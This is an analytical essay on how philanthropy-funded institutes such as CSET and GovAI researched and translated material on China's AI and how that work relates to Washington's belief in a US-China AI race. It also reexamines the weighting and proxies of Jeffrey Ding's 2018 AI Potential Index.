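# Philanthropy-funded research on China's AI and Washington's belief in an AI race

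## Who paid for the research, and what Washington believed before it began

Much of the English-language research on artificial intelligence (AI) in China since 2018 has come from a handful of institutes that depend on philanthropic money, most of it from one foundation. The main ones are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford. Their researchers and others in this circle translate Chinese policy documents, count Chinese scientific papers, estimate budgets and read military contracts, and American officials draw on the results. Over the same years, many people in Washington came to believe that the United States and China are in an AI race that one of them will win. Observers disagree about whether the research strengthened or tempered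 that belief. The answer depends on what the donors hoped to achieve and what officials believed before the money arrived.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

The donors have links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and time. Many effective altruists give to cheap, proven remedies such as malaria prevention. Others put catastrophic risks first, reasoning that even a small chance of preventing a disaster that would affect many generations justifies a large gift. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* describes how the foundation Open Philanthropy followed this reasoning from grants against malaria and parasitic worms to grants on the risks of AI, on which it had spent over $110 million by early 2019.

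Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff choose causes based on how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money already goes to it, and how much additional money could achieve. When it explained a grant to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, Open Philanthropy also mentioned its interest in "growing and empowering the effective altruism community". On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In announcing the change, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

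### CSET and its grants

CSET opened in January 2019 on a single grant of $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Georgetown University said the grant would create the largest center in the United States on AI and policy. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, and already sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018. The foundation believed that he largely shared its concern with getting the most good out of each dollar, though it did not call him an effective altruist.

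Most of his first colleagues had other backgrounds. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, and Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber planning in the office of the Secretary of Defense. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had the closest ties to the donor. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI scene in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI. We can therefore infer very little about what a given analyst believes from who funded the work.

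Three more awards followed in 2021. Good Ventures describes a smaller one made in January, and its *Grants Database* lists the other two under August.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 over five years | To launch CSET |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support, particularly work on security and AI |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 over three years | General support, particularly work on security and AI |
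| August 2021 | $3,330,000 over three years | A study of dual-use research in the biosciences |
| Sum | $105,250,000 | |

CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had raised its grant by $42 million, bringing total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The database contains no single award of $42 million, but the two from August 2021 add up to $42.25 million, which CSET very probably rounded. The total exceeds $100 million even without the bioscience project, since the three awards for general support come to $101.92 million. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, likewise counts the money as a third round of funding. None of these records shows how much went to research on China. General support paid for everything CSET did, including its studies of the American workforce and of cybersecurity.

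Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity, and the foundation added $275,000 in October 2024. CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors by size of gift and lists only Open Philanthropy above $10 million. The lower bands include Effective Giving, Google.org, the Musk Foundation, and some companies with a commercial stake in how Washington thinks about China. Among these companies, Microsoft and Scale AI each gave between $15,000 and $199,999, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Gifts of that size could hardly steer an institute with CSET's budget.

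According to the same policy, CSET sets its research agenda from policymakers' questions and its own staff's proposals. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, said in the 2021 announcement that the funding freed researchers from "short-term project deliverables". The foundation therefore probably did not order particular findings about China. But because CSET draws on policymakers' questions, officials' worries influenced what it studied, and officials who already believe in a race tend to ask who is ahead.

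### GovAI

GovAI is smaller and more academic. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor of international politics at Oxford, founded it in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI names a research group at Yale (2016) and Oxford's Governance of AI Program (2017) as its forerunners, and says it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Open Philanthropy supported both forerunners. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* records $299,320 in July 2017 for Dafoe's work, including two full-time research assistants. Open Philanthropy also states that its 2017 grant to the Future of Humanity Institute helped pay for the Oxford program, and that a later package included money to keep and recruit staff there.

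Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's online reference work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000 by then, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. CSET's first grant alone was about eighteen times Open Philanthropy's total for GovAI, though that total may leave out money that reached GovAI's staff through Oxford. GovAI later received larger awards of $2.5 million, listed in Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support 2024*, and $2.8 million, listed in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*.

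China was one of GovAI's several interests. GovAI's *About Us*, written while the center was still part of the Oxford institute, lists China's AI strategy and malicious use as more immediate policy issues, alongside longer-range questions about international security and public opinion. Jeffrey Ding produced his early index of China's AI potential in this setting.

### What the foundation wanted from CSET

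Open Philanthropy's lengthy explanation of the 2019 grant mentions China only in the biographies of the founding staff. The foundation expected governments to act on AI more often as the technology improved, through big funding decisions or regulation. It thought the effects would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019, so it saw great value in sound advice for the people making those decisions.

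The foundation then criticized the advice officials were getting. It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, that key national security circles were "often overly focused on technological superiority". Danzig argued that superiority is not the same as security, because a lead over a rival does nothing to prevent accidents or deal with what he called emergent effects, which are properties of a whole system that no single part displays. His example was the First World War, which he treated as an emergent consequence of how the powers had adapted to new technology. The foundation's own examples were arms-race dynamics and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. It thought the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these dangers much worse, and it wanted officials who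 took them seriously.

Other Open Philanthropy spending fits this concern. It paid for outreach about Danzig's report, and its *Center for a New American Security Risks from Militarized AI* records $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on measures to prevent miscalculation between states over military AI. That sum is very small beside $55 million, however, and CSET's formal goals were much more neutral in tone. CSET was to assess technology worldwide, "with particular focus on developments in countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", write reports and briefings with practical options, and train people for policy jobs.

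The foundation also listed its reservations. It might be too early to give useful advice, and any new organization runs into unexpected trouble. Matheny's leadership mattered so much that the foundation would have to review the grant if he left. (He did leave, for the Biden administration, and the foundation gave more money.) The reservation most relevant to policy was that CSET, by drawing attention to the link between AI and security, could bring on "premature regulatory attention" and so do harm. The foundation trusted CSET to communicate carefully.

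The foundation did not discuss the risk that a center measuring foreign technology for officials who already care too much about superiority may give them more reason to care about it. CSET's staff reviewed the foundation's text before publication, so it shows what both donor and recipient were content to say in public and may not be a full record of their thinking. Its stated aims are still fair standards for judging the results. By those aims, the grant did well if officials became better informed and gave more weight to accidents and arms races, and badly if they became more absorbed in beating a rival or regulated AI too soon.

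### Race talk in 2017 and 2018

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing such a race back to that year. One reaction it cites is a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS. The article placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

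Technology executives raised the same theme directly with the government. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat" and warned that limits on American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let them pull ahead.

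Transformer's account is secondhand, and its Altman story comes from the New Yorker. The article argues that companies promoted the race for their own ends. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, and an account that starts with the companies is convenient for that funder. But the article also names CSET among the bodies that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking and notes who funded CSET, which counts against the suspicion of bias.

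There is a larger gap between what executives said and what officials believed. One official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Better signs of opinion inside the government are that Congress set up the NSCAI in 2018 and that the foundation was complaining of a fixation on superiority by January 2019. At CSET's opening, Matheny said that demand for policy analysis on AI "has grown much faster than the supply". These signs agree, but they are indications of mood, not measurements.

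CSET cannot have started the talk of an AI race, because its planning began in 2018 and its work in 2019. The dates don't show whether its work later amplified that talk. They are slightly less clear for GovAI, because Open Philanthropy was already funding Dafoe's research in the month China released its plan. But that grant covered two assistants and some travel, so it is unlikely to have caused that year's alarm.

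### Three statements that often run together

Altman, Zuckerberg and the Atlantic article did not all make the same claim. Such talk includes a capability claim, that China is strong in AI; an intent claim, that China seeks dominance through AI; and a race claim, that the United States is in a contest with China which it must win. People often offer evidence for one as if it established the others.

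Claims about China's AI capability depend on its papers, engineers, chips, money and working models, while claims about its intent depend on what Chinese leaders, soldiers and firms write, order and buy. Capability claims can be too high or too low. The 2017 plan is good evidence that the State Council wanted China to lead in AI by 2030, but not that China was strong in AI in 2017. Wanting to lead an industry is also different from wanting to dominate other countries. Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project was a claim about intent too, and it was much more specific than the published plan supports.

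The claim that the United States and China are in an AI race is partly about the technology and partly about the United States, so facts about China alone cannot settle it. It also depends on what counts as winning. The Biden and Trump administrations both spoke of winning a race but defined victory differently. According to Transformer, key Biden officials came to think that whoever first built artificial general intelligence might gain a lasting and decisive advantage, and they tried to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips. For David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is an argument for selling chips abroad.

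CSET's publications contain all three kinds of statement. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) refers to a "narrowing performance gap" between American and Chinese models, says that China is "aggressively pursuing artificial general intelligence", and advertises a symposium titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) highlighted a study of the serious technical obstacles to China's military AI, and reprinted a staff member's sentence that "America is locked in a battle for global leadership in AI". The study and the quotation don't contradict each other, since an official who learns that China trails may worry less, or may decide that the American lead is worth defending with export controls.

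## How Chinese AI documents are chosen, translated and used

Claims about what Chinese leaders intend depend largely on what those leaders write, and most American officials cannot read it. The US government once did much of the translating through its Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated speeches, newspaper articles and official documents from across the communist bloc during the Cold War. *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers*, in The National Interest, recounts that Washington slowly cut the service's funding afterwards, and that its successor, the Open Source Center, stopped serving the public in 2015. CSET took on some of this work when it opened in 2019. Its translation manager had spent 14 years at the CIA, in roles including linguist, analyst and editor, according to his CSET staff profile, *Ben Murphy*.

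China publishes English versions of many official texts, but they are a poor substitute for the originals. A study summarized in China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?* compared passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents, issued between 2013 and 2019, with the official English translations and found both minor and critical differences.

### How a document passes through CSET

CSET translates documents at the request of its own analysts or outside users. The service is free for the US government, academic institutions and nonprofits. Outside users submit a link and ask for a full translation, excerpts, or a summary of one or more documents. CSET may decline a request, put others ahead of it, publish the result on its own website or limit who sees it. Its terms don't require a document to meet any standard of importance, so what CSET translates depends heavily on what its analysts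 and these outside users want to know.

Murphy makes the final decision on how to translate a Chinese term. He keeps a glossary of more than 15,000 terms, which he began in 2019 and CSET made public in December 2024. According to the glossary's *Documentation*, from CSET's public data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), Murphy lists alternative translations after the one he prefers and marks doubtful ones as tentative. ETO warns that he is not an expert in most of the technical fields involved, and that even experts struggle to translate Communist Party catchphrases. Some of his choices are also political judgments. He normally uses an organization's official English name, but he writes "Central Propaganda Department" instead of the official "Central Publicity Department", which he considers misleading.

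CSET adds a short synopsis, a description of the source and notes on terminology to each translation. In April 2025, for example, China's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the news agency Xinhua published an account on the 26th. CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is dated the 28th and lists Murphy as both translator and editor. CSET identified Xinhua as state-run, pointed out that this was the first such session on AI since 2018, and linked to the Chinese original and an archived copy, so anyone who reads Chinese can check the translation.

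CSET can add its own interpretation in the synopsis that introduces a translation. In its synopsis of a 2020 speech by Xi Jinping, CSET (2020) suggested that he was inconsistent in criticizing other countries for "weaponizing" supply chains. That may be fair, but readers learn CSET's opinion of the speech before they read it.

Moon of Alabama (2021), a partisan blog, relayed a claim that CSET's first translation of the same speech made Xi seem to want to disrupt other countries' supply chains, and that CSET corrected the passage after readers objected. The blog got the story from Twitter posts, so it is weak evidence about CSET. But the blogger also came across a second person repeating the alarming version, and a correction doesn't reach everyone who has already quoted the original. One safeguard is to print both languages together. The think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International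 Studies) did this in its version of the speech, *国家中长期经济社会发展战略若干重大问题*, which places each Chinese paragraph below its English translation.

In its annual report for 2023, CSET (2023) said it had translated 510 documents since its founding, mostly from Chinese, and made 192 of them public. The other 318 were for its analysts or outside requesters. It did not break down the 510 by type or requester. CSET published more than 25 translations in 2023 and, by its later account, "dozens" in 2024. The translations it was proudest of included China's 14th Five-Year Plan and the industrial plan Made in China 2025, along with Russia's national AI strategy and Israel's rules for screening foreign investment. When a project involves too many documents for a human translator, CSET's data team makes rough translations with Google's translation service.

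### Scout and the Chinese technology press

Official documents leave out most of what Chinese people write about technology. To cover more of it, CSET launched Scout in September 2023. The tool helps users find Chinese-language writing on science and technology (CSET, *ETO Scout*, 2023). It provides English summaries with links to the original articles and machine translations.

ETO's *Documentation* for Scout lists thirteen sources, one of which is the material CSET's own analysts are reading. The others include the website of China's defense-industry regulator, a newspaper under the Ministry of Science and Technology, the business magazine Caijing, and private technology sites such as 36kr. Editors go through new articles and discard advertisements, explainers that add nothing about China, reports that only summarize foreign developments, and anything vague or repetitive. A machine learning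 model then drafts summaries of the remaining articles. One editor checks each draft against the original article, and a second editor reviews the result.

ETO's *Introducing Scout* said that foreigners could easily oversimplify Chinese technology or fall for hype, and that more Chinese-language information would reduce the risk. A year later, ETO's *New research tools for Chinese science and tech* reported that Scout had users in government, media, industry and academia. ETO advises them not to draw conclusions from Scout about the priorities of "China as a whole". The advice is sound, because the editors choose articles by their own judgment and remove the dull ones. Someone who follows Chinese technology only through Scout may think it more eventful than a regular reader of the same websites would.

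### ChinAI, DigiChina and Interpret: China

Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, is one of three other projects that do similar work with different methods. It relies on Ding's own choice of what to cover. According to an unsigned archive page, its weekly issues contain full translations or detailed summaries of government policies, academic research, industry white papers and media coverage. The page lists more than 15,000 subscribers and describes the newsletter as intended for researchers, policymakers and anyone else who wants primary sources. Open Philanthropy gave grants to GovAI, where Ding worked, but those grants don't establish who, if anyone, paid for the newsletter.

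DigiChina, which Graham Webster runs from Stanford University in partnership with the think tank New America, concentrates on law and policy. According to Stanford's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, it had published more than 80 translations and analyses of policy documents, laws and regulations so that English-language debates about cyber policy would rest on primary sources. Stanford and New America host DigiChina, but this is not evidence that any particular donor funds it.

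Only Interpret: China has confirmed philanthropic funding. CSIS set it up in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, two old foundations outside the effective altruism movement. The project is also the most explicit about how it chooses texts. Its staff and outside specialists consider who wrote and published a text, how widely it is cited, and whether its authors meant it as a signal to readers at home or abroad. They also consider whether it repeats the official line or makes a new argument, and whether it shows the range of debate.

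Interpret is meant for companies and the general public as well as officials, and it covers much more than technology. CSIS's *Interpret* lists collections on China's demographic problems, its food security, the risks of AI and Chinese views of the Soviet collapse. The project had 200 translations by March 2023, according to *U.S. translation project opens window on China's ambitions, fears* (Moriyasu, 2023). In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner named CSIS's growing output of translations as a sign that others had adopted things "core to the CSET model". She was CSET's new interim director and had an interest in crediting it with this influence.

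### The chokepoint articles

In 2018 Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper under the Ministry of Science and Technology, ran a series on 35 technologies that China had to import. CSET published the articles in English for the first time in its May 2022 report *Chokepoints*. Before the series ran, the State Council had acknowledged in a 2016 strategy document that China could not produce several "key core technologies". Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* quotes that document.

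The series is evidence that China was less capable than American warnings of the time suggested. It is more persuasive than an American estimate would be, since a state newspaper has little reason to embarrass Chinese industry in front of foreigners. But the newspaper does have some reason to emphasize dependence on imports, because its parent ministry promotes domestic research and a frightening list of foreign suppliers helps make the case for spending on it. The articles may therefore exaggerate some of the gaps.

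Like other evidence that China trails, the translation could reassure an American official who feared being overtaken. An official who wanted leverage over China could instead use it as a list of targets, because when Chinese industry depends on a foreign supplier, the supplier's government can cut off those supplies.

Five months after CSET published *Chokepoints*, the Biden administration greatly widened its controls on chip exports to China. That timing doesn't show that the translation influenced the decision. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, noted in his interview with Toner that CSET was writing about semiconductor export controls in 2020, so the idea was circulating well before the articles appeared in English. The articles were four years old by then, and Chinese firms may have closed some of the gaps. The translation clearly added a Chinese source's own account of where the country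 was vulnerable, covering 35 technologies.

### One Chinese term, two English ones

Translators usually render the Chinese term 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The first two characters, 通用, mean "general" or "general-purpose", and they come before the four that mean "artificial intelligence". According to Transformer, "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the more direct translation and a less loaded one, since it suggests a technology with uses in many parts of society.

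China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits to "explore development paths" for a kind of AI whose Chinese name can be translated in several ways. If the English version says "artificial general intelligence", an American official who believes that the first country to reach AGI will gain a permanent advantage is likely to conclude that Beijing has entered the race. If it says "general-purpose artificial intelligence", the same official sees an industrial policy for software that many sectors can use. Transformer quotes the term as "general artificial intelligence", which stays close to the Chinese word order and leaves the meaning open. Every version uses the verb "explore", but a reader alarmed by the noun can easily overlook how tentative it is.

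The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have spoken of pursuing AGI, so always translating the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI" would hide a real ambition. Using "AGI" everywhere would attribute the goals of company founders to ministries that may not share them. The translator has to decide from the context and can give both possibilities in a one-line note, but a briefing or news story that quotes the sentence may well leave the note out.

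CSET's own researchers also use the English term "AGI". CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reprints one researcher's remark that Westerners imagine large statistical models to be "the only Chinese path to AGI", when people in China are seriously pursuing several other approaches. The appearance of the phrase in a Chinese document does not show whether Chinese leaders want human-level AI.

Disputes of this kind also arise outside AI. In 2023, CSIS published a commentary on whether a party slogan tells officials to "dare to fight" or "dare to struggle". According to CSIS's *Translation Matters*, the State Department's policy planners relied partly on a problematic translation when they drew key conclusions about China's long-term intentions in a November 2020 study.

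### Whether the selection makes China look more united

Even perfect translations can mislead if the texts chosen are unrepresentative. Government plans set targets, present the state as a single actor, and usually omit the arguments that came before them. If translators favor plans and military writing over trade journalism and academic disputes, their readers may think China is more unified and ambitious than it is.

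*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) set out to correct several beliefs then common abroad, including that China's approach to AI was top-down and monolithic. Ding described ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments all pursuing their own interests. Some had started before the government released its 2017 AI plan. The city of Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. Ding recommended New America's full English translation of the plan and translated other Chinese texts himself. One was a book by the research institute of the technology company Tencent that called for "strong regulations" on AI. Ding also reported that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such calls. People who read only the plan would have learned the government's targets but not about this disagreement.

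CSET's public catalogue only partly supports the worry. Some of its texts do portray a determined rival, including translations of a detailed local plan for military-civil fusion (the policy of steering civilian technology toward the needs of the armed forces) and a complete list of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' talent-recruitment programs. But CSET's *Reports* also lists the 2019 budgets of the foreign ministry, the public security ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The catalogue also includes the AI regulations of Shanghai and Shenzhen, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot* on white papers introduces a market analysis of the AI industry. Budgets and regulations show limits and trade-offs that plans tend to omit. Most of these texts are still official, however, and few would show a reader Chinese people disagreeing with one another.

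How quickly CSET translates a document may also matter. CSET translated the account of the Politburo's AI session in two days. Its *Translation Snapshot* on generative AI safety standards includes a draft standard for training data that China published in April 2024. CSET translated that draft in November 2025, after China had issued the final version. Two documents are too few to establish a pattern, and a technical standard is harder to translate than a news report. But if the difference is typical, Washington gets translations of Xi's speeches much sooner than translations of the rules that govern Chinese companies.

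The size of the effect is not yet known. The 318 unpublished translations could make the overall selection more or less balanced. Measuring the effect on readers would take an experiment, such as giving some officials only the plans and others the plans with Chinese commentary, then comparing their views of China.

Some translators defend the emphasis on official texts. Tanner Greer, who directs the Center for Strategic Translation, told City Journal's *Parsing China* that foreigners can no longer enter most Chinese archives, that officials have stopped giving interviews, and that even visas are hard to get. Documents the party chooses to publish are among the few sources left. Palladium's *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation* (2022) argues that Western statesmen need to interpret the party-state's intentions, and leaders' own words are the obvious place to look. This defense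 is good when the question is what the leadership wants, but weaker when the question is whether ministries, companies and provinces will do as they are told.

CSIS chooses texts that disagree with one another. Its *Translation Tag* on industrial competitiveness sets a speech by Xi on future industries beside a Chinese bank economist's assessment of American tariffs. Moriyasu reports that the project aims to avoid an "escalation spiral", so its founders regard wider reading as a way to lower tension. CSET relies more on warnings. It tells users of its glossary that the terms concentrate on topics of interest to CSET, and users of Scout that the articles do not represent China. These candid warnings appear in technical documentation, which an official who receives a single translated paragraph is unlikely to see.

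## Jeffrey Ding's index and the early case that China's strength was overstated

Translated plans show what Chinese officials wanted from AI, but not how close China was to getting it. Jeffrey Ding's March 2018 report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, also tried to measure China's strength. Ding, who wrote it at GovAI, concluded that China had about half the AI capability of the United States. Several prominent Americans were then predicting that China would soon catch up, and Ding's estimate gave doubters a number to cite in response.

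### How the index works

Ding identified four drivers of AI progress: hardware, chiefly the chips that train and run AI systems; data for the systems to learn from; research and algorithms; and a commercial sector that turns research into products. Because these drivers are hard to measure directly, he looked for proxies for each one and kept only those with reliable figures for both China and the United States. He expressed each proxy as a share of the world total, averaged the proxies within each driver, and then averaged the four results with equal weight to get the AI Potential Index. A score of 100 would mean that one country had complete control of AI technology.

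| Driver | Proxy | China (% of world) | United States (% of world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4 | 50 |
| | Financing of companies that make FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), 2017 | 7.6 | 42.4 |
| | *Average* | *5.8* | *46.2* |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| | Presentations at the AAAI conference, a leading AI meeting, 2015 | 20.5 | 48.4 |
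| | *Average* | *16.8* | *37.3* |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23 | 42 |
| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
| | Equity funding of AI startups, 2017 | 48 | 38 |
| | *Average* | *25.9* | *41.1* |
| AI Potential Index | Mean of the four drivers | 17.1 | 32.5 |

Ding rounded the scores to 17 for China and 33 for the United States. The gap varies by driver. China scores about an eighth as high as the United States in hardware and nearly two-thirds as high in the commercial sector, and it leads in data.

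Weighting the drivers equally also gives the proxies very unequal weights. The number of mobile phone users, the proxy for data, determines a quarter of each country's score, while each of the three commercial proxies determines a twelfth. The most heavily weighted proxy is also the one on which China has its biggest lead. If we remove data and average the other three drivers, China's score is only 39 percent of the American score.

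### How much data would have to matter

Some people thought data deserved even more weight than that. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, called data the "primary means of production" and argued that China's lead in data would outweigh its weaknesses in other areas. Ding used the index to work out how important data would have to be for the two countries to tie.

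Suppose each of the other drivers has a weight of 1 and data has a weight of *w*. China's weighted total is then 48.5 + 20.0*w*, and the American total is 124.6 + 5.5*w*. They are equal when *w* is 76.1 divided by 14.5, or about 5.25. Because the index is a plain mean of four numbers, there is a shortcut: the tying weight is 1 + 4(32.5 − 17.1)/14.5, where 14.5 is China's lead in data. This also gives 5.25. (The rounded scores of 33 and 17 give 5.4.)

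Ding wrote that data would need to be "over four times" as important as each other driver for the countries to tie. He multiplied the data scores by a factor, divided the other scores by the same factor, and found that the countries tied when the factor was about 2.29. The relative weight of data is the square of that factor, again about 5.25, so "over four times" is correct but imprecise, and the exact figure makes his case slightly stronger. Data would have to account for about 64 percent of the index instead of 25 percent.

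This calculation doesn't refute Lu, because someone who thinks data matters more than everything else combined can accept a weight of 64 percent. Ding noted that a survey of AI experts had found no consensus on how much each driver matters. He also suggested that data could become less important as AI systems learned more from simulations, a point he credited to Helen Toner, who later joined CSET.

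The result also depends on whether phone users are a good measure of data. Ding chose them because he had forecasts of China's share of the world's data but no matching figures for the United States. One forecast put China's share at 30 percent by 2030. If we use that figure and leave the American share at 5.5 percent, the tying weight falls to about 3.1. The table also contains an error, because its two phone shares imply different world totals, 7.0 billion users for China's share and 7.6 billion for America's. If we use 7.6 billion for both, China's share drops to about 18.5 percent and the tying weight rises to nearly 6, though China's index score still rounds to 17.

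### What the score leaves out

Ding called the index a "first-cut estimate" and told readers to focus on the relative sizes of the scores rather than the exact numbers. He also warned that it could not capture factors such as the quality of data or the presence of exceptional researchers. Its proxies hide differences in quality. For example, he counted 39,200 AI experts in China and 78,700 in the United States, but reported that nearly half of those in the United States had more than ten years of experience, compared with a quarter of those in China. He later told Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that there is no standard way to count AI specialists and that some Chinese workers who claim the title have only technical certificates.

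The index may well have understated the American lead in hardware, because it contains no measure of GPUs. Ding described these chips, first designed for graphics, as the best option for training AI. Four of the ten leading American chipmakers specialized in them, and none of the ten leading Chinese ones did. The index's only proxy specific to AI hardware is the money raised by makers of FPGAs, and he had found just two such companies in each country.

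Ding made other choices that counted against China. He left out supercomputers because their usefulness for AI was still speculative, although China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest in June 2017 and the United States had 168. For investment between 2012 and 2016, he used the Wuzhen Institute's estimate, which gives China a much smaller share than a report by the research firm IT Juzi and Tencent's research institute, though the period that report covers is unclear. The following table recalculates the index with these alternatives, using figures from Ding's report.

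| Version of the index | China | United States | China as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.1 | 32.5 | 53 |
| Without the data driver | 16.2 | 41.5 | 39 |
| With IT Juzi and Tencent's investment shares | 19.3 | 33.2 | 58 |
| With supercomputers added to hardware | 19.3 | 31.5 | 61 |
| With both of the last two changes | 21.5 | 32.1 | 67 |

The United States stays well ahead in every version, so Ding's ranking is more secure than his ratio. Indices with other categories also put the United States first. Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, used six categories, two of which China led, and gave the United States 44.2 points to China's 32.3, or 73 percent of the American score. The 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's Global Vibrancy Tool combines 42 indicators and ranks China a distant second. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) combined expert judgment with objective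 data to set its weights, and the United States came first there too.

A single year's score also doesn't measure the rate of change. China's share of presentations at the AAAI conference rose from 12.1 percent in 2010 to 20.5 percent in 2015, while the American share fell from 55.2 to 48.4 percent. China's share of the world's startup funding rose much faster, from 11.3 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. With the 2016 funding share, China's index score would have been about 14.

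That surge was a poor predictor of later investment. In 2025 American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), a newsletter's summary of Stanford's annual AI Index. Chinese state funds complicate the comparison, according to the newsletter. Ding had suggested calculating the index for earlier years to project trends but did not do so in the report.

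There is also some ambiguity about what the index measures, because Ding named it an index of potential but wrote that it approximates a country's overall AI capabilities. Most of the proxies count inputs to AI, such as money and engineers, and only the conference presentations count finished AI research. A country with half its rival's inputs could produce systems that are nearly as good or far worse.

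In August 2019 Ding was more critical of his own method. On the *AI Alignment Podcast*, produced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, he called his data proxy "very raw" and said that counting phone users obviously wouldn't show who would lead in self-driving cars. By then he had testified to a congressional commission, where he replaced the single score with separate comparisons of scientific inputs and outputs, layers of the AI industry, and subfields such as computer vision.

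### Winning and military AI

Ding also disputed the belief that China is winning the AI arms race. He cited the index, but first said that China may define "winning" differently from the United States. The Chinese government's 2017 plan aimed to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020 and to lead in some fields by 2025, on the way to its 2030 goal. It also set targets for the industry's output. Ding estimated that meeting the 2020 output target required the core AI industry to grow tenfold in three years, and he concluded that economic benefit was the main immediate reason for China's push.

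He also argued that the four drivers need not be zero-sum, with one side gaining only what the other loses. American chipmakers sold to China, and researchers from around the world wrote papers together. American investors' deals with Chinese AI startups rose from 5 in 2016 to 20 in 2017, and Chinese investors' deals with American startups rose from 19 to 31.

Ding argues against zero-sum thinking in his text, but his best-known number, the index score, cannot reflect this mutual benefit. Each score is a share of a world total, so one country's score can rise only if others' scores fall. If every country doubled its chips, data, researchers and investment, every score would stay the same.

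None of the eight proxies concerns weapons, so the "half" figure doesn't directly measure military AI. Ding thought there was limited material evidence that China was militarizing AI. Much of the Chinese academic writing on the subject was abstract and often focused on projects of DARPA, the American defense research agency. He found no consensus within China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and noted that other parts of the government often disagreed with the PLA.

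But Ding took military AI seriously. He expected the PLA to adopt more unmanned vehicles in all its services, and thought swarms of drones and smarter missiles could challenge American forces in the Pacific. The most immediate uses might be fairly limited and defensive, such as offsetting American superiority near China and protecting China's nuclear deterrent. Over the longer term, he wrote, military AI could provide a "decisive strategic advantage". Officials who already believed in a race could cite that phrase as easily as skeptics could cite the index.

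### How the press reported it

Journalists mostly reported the index. Axios ran the headline *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says*, which presented a share of inputs as a judgment of quality. The article said that China led in data, but that this data was narrow because it all came from inside China. It left out the index's equal weights, its use of proxies and Ding's warning that it was a first attempt. Ding told the reporter that some of the rhetoric about China's advances was "overblown" and that the United States should keep trying to attract talented researchers.

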